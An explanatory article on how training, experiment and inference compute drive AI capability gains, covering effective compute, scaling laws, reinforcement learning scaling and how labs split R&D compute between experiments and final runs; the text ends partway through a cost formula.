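# How compute drives AI progress, and what a sudden rise in effective compute would do

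## What compute is used for, and what "effective compute" means

Compute is the computing power used for artificial intelligence. The term covers both the specialised chips that developers own or rent and the arithmetic those chips perform. Developers use compute to train models, to run experiments that lead to better training methods, and to run finished models for customers and, increasingly, for their own researchers. Compute accounts for the majority of AI companies' expenses, according to a February 2026 entry in *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development.

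AI systems have become far more capable while the compute behind them has grown enormously, and this growth could have caused the gains in several ways. More compute lets a developer train a bigger model. It also lets the developer run more experiments and so find better methods, which get more capability out of each chip. How much each of these contributes determines what would happen if the supply of usable compute suddenly jumped, or if chips stayed scarce while the number of researchers (human or artificial) kept rising.

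### Counting compute

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Large training runs take so many that researchers talk in orders of magnitude, meaning factors of ten. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP is one order of magnitude. A doubling is about 0.3 orders of magnitude, and a fivefold increase is about 0.7.

FLOP are the natural measure of compute already used, while available compute is counted in chips. Because chips differ so much in power, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts them all into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor from 2022. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, at the 16-bit precision common in training. Real training runs get perhaps 40% of that, so an hour on one H100 yields roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The largest known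 training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. That is equivalent to about 350 million H100-hours, or 100,000 H100s running for nearly five months.

### Where a chip-hour goes

A lab with one H100 free for an hour could add that hour to a training run. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. In the first stage, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In the second, called post-training, developers refine the model for particular tasks, often by having it attempt problems and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as a growing source of improvement, though more compute in the first stage still helps. A model's training compute is all the FLOP used to produce its weights, across both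 stages.

A researcher could instead use the hour for an experiment. Suppose she suspects that a change to the model's architecture (the layout of the computations inside it) would make training cheaper. She trains two small models, one with the change and one without, compares them, and deletes both. This is called experiment compute, because the lab keeps the finding but never releases the models. An hour is only enough for a very small test, more than eight orders of magnitude smaller than a training run like Grok 4's, so the lab needs more experiments to check whether the finding holds at full size.

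The remaining option is inference, which means running a model that already exists. The hour might go to answering customers' questions, which earns money for more chips, or to running an AI agent that writes the code for the researcher's experiment and reads the results. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Agents compete with experiments for chips, but they also make experiment compute more valuable, because the experiments they propose need chips to run on.

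R&D compute is the total used for experiments, inference for research agents and final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that it made up roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and that the other half served users.

In practice these categories overlap. Post-training by trial and error consists largely of running the model to produce attempts, as in inference, but the results are used to update the weights. Models also write text that later models train on. And a developer can get better answers without further training by letting a model work through more intermediate steps before it replies. Bengio and colleagues call this inference-time scaling and report especially large gains from it in mathematics, software engineering and science. So two models with the same training compute can perform quite differently, depending on how many intermediate steps each one works through.

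### Effective compute

A better training method lets a lab reach the same capability with fewer FLOP, or a higher capability with the same FLOP. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter illustrates this with a graph that has training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. Each method traces a rising line, and an improved method shifts the line to the left. The size of the shift, expressed as a factor, is the innovation's compute-equivalent gain.

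Software efficiency, A, is the accumulated result of all such moves since some base year. "Software" here includes data as well as algorithms, since cleaner or better-chosen training text also cuts the FLOP needed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines its version of A as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. In its simple example, the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. On that measure, A in 2026 is 700 times its 2019 value.

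Effective compute, E, is then software efficiency multiplied by training compute, T:

E = A × T

Suppose a lab does a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and A is 1 for the methods in use at the time. xAI's Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed this size, in February 2025. If someone then finds a method that halves the compute needed for any given result, A becomes 2, and 10²⁶ FLOP achieve what would have taken 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the old methods, without the lab buying any more chips. If another method cuts the requirement by a further factor of five, and the two gains combine without interfering, A becomes 10 and the run is equivalent to 10²⁷ FLOP with the old methods.

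Because E is a product, the growth of its factors adds up when measured in orders of magnitude. If training compute grows fivefold in a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) and software efficiency grows threefold (0.5), effective compute grows fifteenfold (1.2). The threefold figure is only for illustration; the best guess for software efficiency in Epoch AI's newsletter essay is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

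The formula treats A as one number that holds at every scale, which means that the old and new lines on the graph are parallel. If the new line is steeper, the method saves proportionally more compute at 10²⁶ FLOP than at 10²⁰, so A rises with T even if nobody has a new idea. The formula also assumes that the old method would eventually have reached the same result with enough chips. If it would have stalled first, a figure such as "10²⁷ old FLOP" is meaningless, because no amount of compute would have been enough. A can also differ between skills. A large set of worked mathematics problems may save a great deal of compute in training a model to write good proofs and almost none in training it to write good prose. And T leaves out the compute a model uses while answering. Effective compute is still a useful measure, but a claim that it rose tenfold should specify the scale and the tasks.

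### A scale for capability

Effective compute measures what goes in. For what comes out, the most convenient yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, according to Epoch AI. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For models without such reasoning the pace was 6 points a year. (Only differences between scores carry meaning. Nobody should read 166 as 10% more capable than 151.)

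Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI in their calculations, though they acknowledge its flaws. Developers can tune a model to do well on tests in ways that do not carry over to real work. A single score also hides a model's relative strengths and weaknesses. Astra set the record on the mathematics version of the index, at 170, but scored three points below Fable 5.1 on the software-engineering version.

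### How fast compute is growing

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated on 5 November 2026). The 90% interval is four to six times a year. Over the whole period, this growth compounds to a factor of about 10,000. Growth was already fast long before ChatGPT, since Epoch AI's first study of the trend found an increase of about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2022.

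Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Training costs grow 3.5 times a year, and the chip performance a dollar buys has grown about 1.49 times a year since 2023. Together these give growth of 5.2 times a year, close to the observed rate, though the periods do not match exactly. Developers use the money to run more chips in parallel, and they also train for longer.

The world's supply of AI chips grows more slowly. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated from chip-sales data that global AI computing capacity had been doubling every seven months since 2022, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. That average includes an exceptional surge in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI's newer estimate, from 29 October 2026, tracks the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly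 sixfold growth in 2023. There are signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The January estimate covers the total stock and the October one covers additions to it, so both could be right. But the stock's growth has slowed too. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports a November estimate by Epoch AI that compares all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 with the total a year earlier. Peak arithmetic performance grew by a factor of 2.6, which again means a doubling in about nine months. Nine months is therefore the better figure for current growth, while seven months better describes the whole period since 2022.

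In the same comparison, capacity for running AI agents rose 4.6 times in that year, far more than peak arithmetic did, so counting in H100-equivalents can understate its growth. Agent capacity rose more because agents work with long contexts that strain a chip's memory and its links to other chips, and Nvidia's recent designs improved those most. The 4.6 figure is modelled, and in a check on one real model, a new chip delivered about half of what the calculation implied. The compute available for research agents may thus be growing faster than the compute available for training, on the same chips.

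According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year while the world's chips grow 2.5-fold, those runs must use a larger share of the chips each year or use them for longer.

Training figures for 2026 are much less certain, because developers of closed models do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and labels the figure "Speculative". The figure is based on comparisons with estimates for earlier models, and its plausible range spans a factor of four. Grok 4, released in July 2025, was still the largest known run in September 2026. If the record had grown fivefold a year from there, someone would have trained a model with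 about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Perhaps someone has, but no run of that size is on public record, and according to the essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Fivefold annual growth describes 2020 to early 2025 well, but for later years it is closer to an extrapolation.

### Why the inputs are hard to tell apart

Three inputs are competing explanations for AI progress: training compute; experiment throughput, which is the number and size of the experiments a lab can finish in a given time; and insight about architectures, data or training methods, whether it comes from a person or an AI system.

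They have all grown at once. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute rose about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold a year, which nearly matches the growth of the largest training runs. The ECI's rise of 14 points a year reflects better methods and longer thinking as well as more training compute. Dividing those 14 points by the 0.7 orders of magnitude that training compute gains in a year gives 20 points per tenfold increase, which therefore overstates the effect of training compute alone. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that causation runs in both directions, because more capable AI can raise economic output, and higher output finances more compute.

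Economists measure how strongly an input affects an output by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in the output when that input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If the pace of software progress has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to experiment compute, 1% more experiment compute makes progress 0.5% faster. If the elasticity stays at 0.5 as compute grows, ten times the compute makes progress 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as fast. But the elasticity can change, and it would fall towards zero if there were plenty of chips but nobody to think of good experiments.

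It is hard to tell from the historical record how much compute and staff each contribute to software progress. Suppose a lab's experiment compute quadruples, its research staff doubles, and its software progress becomes twice as fast. This history fits perfectly with an elasticity of 0.5 for compute and 0 for staff (4^0.5 = 2), 0 for compute and 1 for staff (2^1 = 2), or 0.25 for compute and 0.5 for staff (4^0.25 × 2^0.5 = 2). But if the lab then got ten times the experiment compute with the same staff, progress would become 3.2 times as fast in the first case, would not speed up in the second, and would become 1.8 times as fast in the third.

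Better data would narrow this down, but the companies hold much of it. Cunningham and colleagues say the biggest unknowns are how fast algorithmic efficiency grows within labs, what fraction of R&D spending goes to each input, and how much AI models contribute to research, measured directly. Outsiders have to look for cases where the inputs varied separately, such as a developer with good researchers but few chips, or an old method retrained at several sizes alongside a new one.

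## How more training compute makes a model more capable

The cleanest evidence comes from experiments in which a developer trains one kind of model at many sizes with the same method. Only the amount of compute and how the developer divides it between a bigger model and a longer training run vary. The results fall on smooth curves called scaling laws.

### Loss, parameters and tokens

These curves predict loss, which measures how badly a model guesses text. During pre-training, the first stage of training, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a lot of text. A loss of 2 means the right token typically got a probability of e⁻², or about 14%. A lower loss is better, but it can't reach zero because nobody can fully predict what a writer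 will put next.

A model's loss depends mainly on two numbers: N, the count of its parameters (another word for weights), and D, the count of tokens it trains on. Together they also fix the compute, C:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Passing the token through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) compared this shortcut with a full count and found it accurate to within about 10% for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters.

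Their main question was how to split a fixed compute budget between N and D. They trained over 400 models on 5 to 500 billion tokens each and fitted this formula to the losses:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. Each of these two terms shrinks as a power of its input, so increasing only model size or only the amount of text brings diminishing returns. A developer who uses the available compute for a giant model trained on little text ends up with a tiny second term and a large third one.

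Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens, was roughly in that state. The formula gives it a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.25. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, over 7 percentage points better than Gopher. Getting more from the same compute counts as an efficiency gain, so this result belongs to software progress as much as to scaling. Hoffmann and colleagues advised growing parameters and tokens in equal proportion, which in practice became a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

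### A tenfold increase, worked through

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. If training compute grows tenfold and parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion, each grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.16.

| | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁴ |
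| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Penalty for model size | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.86 |

The loss falls by only about 0.07, which means the typical probability given to each correct token rises from about 14.4% to 15.5%. These small gains multiply across tokens, so the larger model would give a real 100-token passage a probability more than a thousand times higher than the smaller model would.

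The published constants turn out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published graph and fitted the formula again. The original fit had stopped too early because of a badly scaled setting in the optimiser, as a lead author of the original work later confirmed, and rounding the exponents for print added further error. Taken at face value, the original fit recommends about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts both the team's other two methods and the model it actually built. The corrected version is:

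L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The corrected constants put Chinchilla almost exactly at its optimum. A compute budget is well split when 1% more parameters would lower the loss as much as 1% more tokens. Each effect is proportional to the corresponding loss penalty multiplied by its exponent. With the corrected constants, this product is 0.028 for both. With the published constants, it is 0.028 for parameters and 0.046 for tokens, which implies that the model should have been smaller and trained on more text.

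With the corrected constants, the tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.053 instead of 0.072. The results are closer when measured as a fraction of the avoidable loss (the part above the constant term). The increase removes 29% of it with the published constants and 34% with the corrected ones. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes roughly a third of the avoidable loss that remains.

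How far such curves extend has to be tested empirically. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes scaling laws as regularities of a controlled family of experiments, not universal physical laws. Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-compute runs used up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Chinchilla was a successful test at about 200 times that amount, and Grok 4 took more than 800 times as much compute as Chinchilla.

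### From loss to capability

Users care about what a model can do rather than its loss. Accuracy on a given benchmark tends to follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls. It stays near the floor while the tasks are too hard, then climbs steeply, then flattens once the model answers nearly all the questions correctly. The same 0.07 drop in loss can therefore raise one test score a lot and barely change another. Indices such as the ECI address this by combining tests of different difficulty.

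Cunningham and colleagues regressed the ECI on the natural logarithm of training compute, across models in Epoch AI's data, and got a slope of about 6.5. A tenfold increase in compute (2.3 natural-log units) therefore goes with a rise of about 15 points, which is close to a year of frontier progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The relationship looks nearly linear in the logarithm of compute over many orders of magnitude, so each further 15 points takes another tenfold increase.

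The regression predicts a typical model's score well from its compute, but it cannot establish that compute alone would have produced that score. Models trained with more compute also tend to be newer, with better architectures and cleaner data, so the slope includes some of the effect of those improvements. Labs reserve their largest runs for the recipes that did best in small trials, so those models would have outscored others even at equal size. Both raise the slope. Other errors lower it. Estimates of training compute are noisy, which flattens any fitted line, and some small models score well because they learned from the output of much larger ones.

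A stricter comparison looks only at models that share a training recipe. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), whose method underlies the ECI, compares four sizes of model within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Within a generation, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 on the paper's own scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. That is about 9 ECI points, based on the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the two scales, with a range of about 6 to 11 across the three generations.

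A slope of 9 points per tenfold increase in training compute is probably closer than 15 to the effect of adding compute alone, but the estimate comes from only twelve models from one company, none newer than 2024. The newest family gave the lowest slope, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. A slope of 9 may also be too low for a lab that can adapt its methods to a larger budget. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a slope of 9 yields about 6 points a year, and a slope of 15 yields about 10. Either figure would explain a large part of the observed 14 points a year, but not all of it.

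GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, offers a rough check on the link between training compute and capability. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow drew a trend through eight Llama 3 models and used it to predict GPT-4.5's gain from having about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 landed on or above the trend. Ho and colleagues' scores are consistent with this. GPT-4.5 gets 2.09, which is 0.49 above GPT-4, while the Llama slope alone predicts a gain of 0.39. Two years of better methods could easily account for the difference.

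### Reinforcement learning

Besides training models to predict text, developers use compute for reinforcement learning (RL), the trial-and-error part of post-training. They have put much more into RL since late 2024. RL used little compute at first. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, equal to 3.75% of its pre-training compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between two successive reasoning models, o1 and o3.

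Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours finding out what such increases buy. They trained mostly an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems and tracked its pass rate, R, on problems held out of training. Their curve is:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^s)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, R_max is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and s is the steepness. If s is 1, raising RL compute from M to ten times M takes the model from 50% to 91% of its possible gain, and another factor of ten takes it only to 99%. In the largest test, the curve was fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, which then continued to 100,000. The second half closely followed the prediction.

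The ceiling depends on the model, dataset and recipe. Larger models and better recipes had higher ceilings. Computing the model's final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while several popular tweaks changed only how quickly the model reached its ceiling. Some methods that looked best with little compute fell behind with more.

It is unclear whether RL at the frontier is near such a ceiling, because the early part of an S-curve looks much like a straight line. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a curve that levels off and a straight line, both plotted against the logarithm of compute, fit the RL training of a 14-billion-parameter model well over the observed range. They would give very different forecasts for a hundredfold increase in compute.

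How much a model gains from RL also depends on its pre-training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where models take little compute to train and every move can be checked. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and then ran RL on puzzles. The loss after pre-training predicted how well a model would do after RL, and models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. When the total compute budget was small, it was best to spend nearly all of it on pre-training. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for a 20-million-parameter model. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics also improved faster during RL after longer pre-training, but this result comes from a single model.

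In the chess results, RL clearly raised the share of puzzles that models solved on the first try, but for the larger models it hardly changed the share solved at least once in 16 tries. This partly supports the old suspicion that RL only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. On hard puzzles, though, RL also led the model to play correct moves that it had almost never played before.

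So there is probably no single rate at which RL compute improves capability. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) similarly concludes that results depend on how the base model and the choice of problems interact, as well as on total compute. The published runs are also small. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for RL remain largely unpublished, so the developers who have tested RL at frontier scale know much more than outsiders.

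### Compute at the time of use

A trained model can also do better by working longer on each question. The simplest way is to let it try several times. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 64% chance of solving it within 20 attempts and a 99% chance within 100. This only helps if someone can tell which attempt is right, as with a computer program that must pass a test. Reasoning models mostly use the extra compute for one long chain of steps, in which later steps can build on earlier ones and correct mistakes.

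Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute. A 7-billion-parameter model can generate ten tokens with the compute a 70-billion-parameter model needs for one. This changes how a developer should divide training compute between model size and data. The compute used to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, could instead have trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens, or 2,000 per parameter. By the corrected formula, the smaller model's loss would be about 0.06 worse, if the formula holds at that ratio, but it could make ten times as many attempts with the same compute.

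In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) expressed this trade-off as a scaling law covering parameters, tokens and attempts. They fitted it to 106 models and found that the best model is much smaller, and trained for much longer, than the 20-token rule implies. Models they then trained this way beat conventional ones given equal inference compute. All of their models had under a billion parameters and were tested on simple tasks, and the attempts were separate samples, so the result may not carry over to long reasoning. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the 20-token rule only minimises loss for a given training budget, and companies already train small models past it because they are cheaper to run.

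In their model of AI research labour, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that one more ECI point is equivalent to 16% to 35% more inference compute. The 15 points that go with tenfold training compute would then be equivalent to about 10 to 90 times the inference compute. They call the range out of date. The underlying estimates are from 2023, before reasoning models, and combine two studies that used different tasks.

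### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, looked like a counterexample to this pattern. Earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, another such step would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. But GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, and it was clearly better. It scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a lead as large as a year of progress at the frontier.

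Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the drop by how compute was split between pre-training and post-training. Until about September 2024, most language models got around 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. Then researchers found ways to make reinforcement learning work at larger scale, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimates, from limited data, that the new techniques cut the pre-training compute needed for the same performance about tenfold. In its illustration, a model with $2 million of post-training can reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training instead of $200 million.

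OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the experiment compute and the post-training data, and was under pressure from Anthropic, whose models were better at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes that OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's coding, worse than that of a smaller Anthropic model, as a disaster. (On Ho and colleagues' general scale GPT-4.5 was slightly ahead of that model, so the failure was a matter of which skills the compute had bought.)

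GPT-5 therefore shows that a model trained with more FLOP is not always better, which is compatible with the claim that more compute helps when the method stays the same. Effective compute rose because software efficiency improved by more than training compute fell. If the Llama slope applies, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5 matches the gain expected from a roughly 30-fold increase in compute under the old methods, although some of that lead comes from GPT-5 reasoning for longer before it answers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

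Rebalancing compute toward post-training could not keep improving models indefinitely without a large increase in total compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, a post-training budget that starts at 1% of pre-training reaches 10% after four months and equals it after eight. Post-training is then half the total, so tripling it again would double total compute if pre-training stayed the same. Epoch AI expected this to push GPT-6 above GPT-4.5 in training compute. GPT-6 Astra has since come out, but outsiders cannot easily check the forecast without published figures for closed models.

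### When data runs short

The Chinchilla formula assumes an unlimited supply of text. By one of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods, the best use of 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP is to train a trillion-parameter model on 26.5 trillion tokens. With about 100 times more compute, the best model would need 292 trillion tokens. Developers need even more text if they train smaller models for longer so that the models are cheaper to run.

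If Chinchilla's developers had been limited to 1.4 trillion tokens of text, they could have used ten times the compute only to train a bigger model. The published formula predicts that loss would then have fallen by 0.045, instead of 0.072 with enough text. The next tenfold increase would have reduced it by just 0.021, instead of 0.051, and no amount of compute would have brought it below 1.85. With the corrected constants, the first gap is smaller (0.045 against 0.053), but the gains with fixed data still fall further behind with each increase in compute.

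Developers can work around a fixed supply of text by filtering it for quality or reusing good sources. Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, went through Wikipedia more than three times, though their formula describes text that a model sees only once. Developers can also have a large model write training text for a smaller one. This in effect turns compute into data, and it makes it hard to say how much training compute the smaller model had.

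RL needs little new text, but it needs problems with checkable answers and simulated workplaces where a model can practise. Epoch AI lists shortages of high-quality text and of these practice environments as possible limits on further scaling. Cunningham and colleagues expect the supply of post-training environments to be easier to expand than the supply of text, because developers are only beginning to learn how to build good environments and AI systems could help design them.

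## How research compute is spent, and what experiments need

Finding better training methods, such as those behind GPT-5, also takes compute. Outsiders have figures for only a few developers. At each of them, this search used most of the R&D compute, and the training runs for released models used between about 4% and 23%.

### From an idea to a released model

Suppose a researcher suspects that her lab's next model would do better with more computer code and less web text in its training data. No theory predicts the best mixture, so she has to train models on different mixtures and compare them. At full size, each comparison would take as much compute as training a new flagship model. She therefore starts with tiny models and tests only the most promising mixtures on larger ones.

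*LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose such mixtures, reports the compute used in each step. A GPU-hour is an hour on one AI processor, here Nvidia's GH200. The FLOP figures follow from the 6 × N × D rule. The table leaves out some runs with a second model design.

| Parameters | Tokens | FLOP per run | GPU-hours per run | Runs | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 1 billion | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 0.2 | 3,072 | 700 |
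| 60 million | 2 billion | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.7 | 2,048 | 1,400 |
| 100 million | 3.2 billion | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 | 1,024 | 1,800 |
| 1 billion | 32 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 233 | 30 | 7,000 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 1,700 | 10 | 17,000 |

The ten largest runs took more than four times as much compute as the 6,000 or so smallest ones combined. With more compute, the researcher could test more mixtures at the smallest sizes or test more of them at larger sizes, where the results are more reliable. She could also get answers sooner. The 1,024 runs at 100 million parameters take nearly five days on 16 chips but under two hours on 1,024 chips. Each result shapes the next experiment, so cutting the wait for each answer from a week to a day can raise the number of rounds in a year from about 50 to several hundred.

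Once several changes look good, the lab combines them into one recipe and runs ablations, which means training again with one change removed each time. If the score doesn't drop, the removed change was useless or another change already provides the same benefit. For ten changes this takes eleven runs, one with every change and ten with one change removed, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

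Ablations are most informative when run at close to the size of the model they are meant to inform, so they can take a lot of compute. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu et al., 2026) analysed the complete training logs of Moshi, a speech model from the French lab Kyutai. Only 80 of the 3,534 logged runs were ablations, but 13 of them each took more than a GPU-year.

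The lab then trains the old and new recipes at several increasing sizes and fits a curve to each, to see whether the advantage lasts. The largest run in the table is about 260,000 times smaller than Grok 4's, so a frontier developer has many more sizes to test. A trial at a tenth of Grok 4's compute would take about 35 million H100-hours, or $70 million at $2 an hour. If each run is ten times larger, the same budget covers only a tenth as many. A lab can therefore try thousands of ideas on tiny models but perhaps only one or two recipes near full scale before it commits to the final run.

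AI research needs more than compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how researchers also have to write evaluations, build the infrastructure for large tests, catch bugs and merge the successful ideas into one training run. A failure in any of these can delay the rest.

### Why small tests can mislead

Chance can hide a small gain or create the appearance of one. Two models trained by the same method get slightly different scores because they start from different random weights and see the text in a different order. Suppose scores vary by about one point from run to run (one standard deviation), and a new mixture really adds half a point. For that gain to be twice its standard error, the researcher needs 32 runs with each mixture.

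Testing more ideas produces more false positives. If a lab tests 100 useless ideas and accepts any result that chance would produce one time in twenty, about five will pass. A second test on larger models catches most of them, but it uses more compute.

Small models may also be too weak to show whether a change helps. A change that helps with difficult proofs will show no benefit in a model that can't solve any of them. A new method may also lose to an old one because the researcher ran it with settings tuned for the old one. For example, the best learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, can differ across methods and model sizes.

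Finally, a real gain can shrink, grow or reverse with scale, as it did for some of Khatri and colleagues' reinforcement learning methods. Some problems, such as instability late in a long run or faults in coordinating thousands of chips, never appear in small runs.

A false positive wastes the compute used for the larger test that exposes it. A false negative can be worse because researchers rarely return to an idea that failed its first test, and the lab may never learn what it missed. More compute for experiments reduces both kinds of error, but researchers still need good ideas to test.

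### How much goes to final runs

Five estimates give a sense of how developers divide their R&D compute:

| Developer or model | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | Reported spending, estimated training costs |
| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | Stock-market filing, estimated training costs |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | Stock-market filing, estimated training costs |
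| OLMo 3 | 8.34 million GPU-hours | 17.8% | Measured GPU-hours |
| Moshi | 3 million GPU-hours | Under 4% | Logs and totals from the developer |

The OpenAI figure comes from an October 2025 estimate by Epoch AI. Documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024 listed $3 billion for training compute that year and $1 billion for research compute, with research costs spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which put research costs incurred in 2024 at $2 billion and total R&D at $5 billion. Assuming three years would have raised the total to $6 billion. The documents' figures for the last quarter of 2024 were projections.

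Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5's final run by multiplying the probable number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rental price ($1.50 to $3 per chip-hour). The geometric midpoints of these ranges give about $390 million. Denain and Wu (2026) put the total for all of OpenAI's released models from that period at about $500 million in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of that total, so a mistake about the size of its cluster would change the 10% share considerably.

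Denain and Wu then did a similar calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. Both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and disclosed what they had spent on R&D compute. To allow for the delay between training and release, Denain and Wu compared each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later. They estimated the FLOP behind each model and converted them to dollars:

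cost = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

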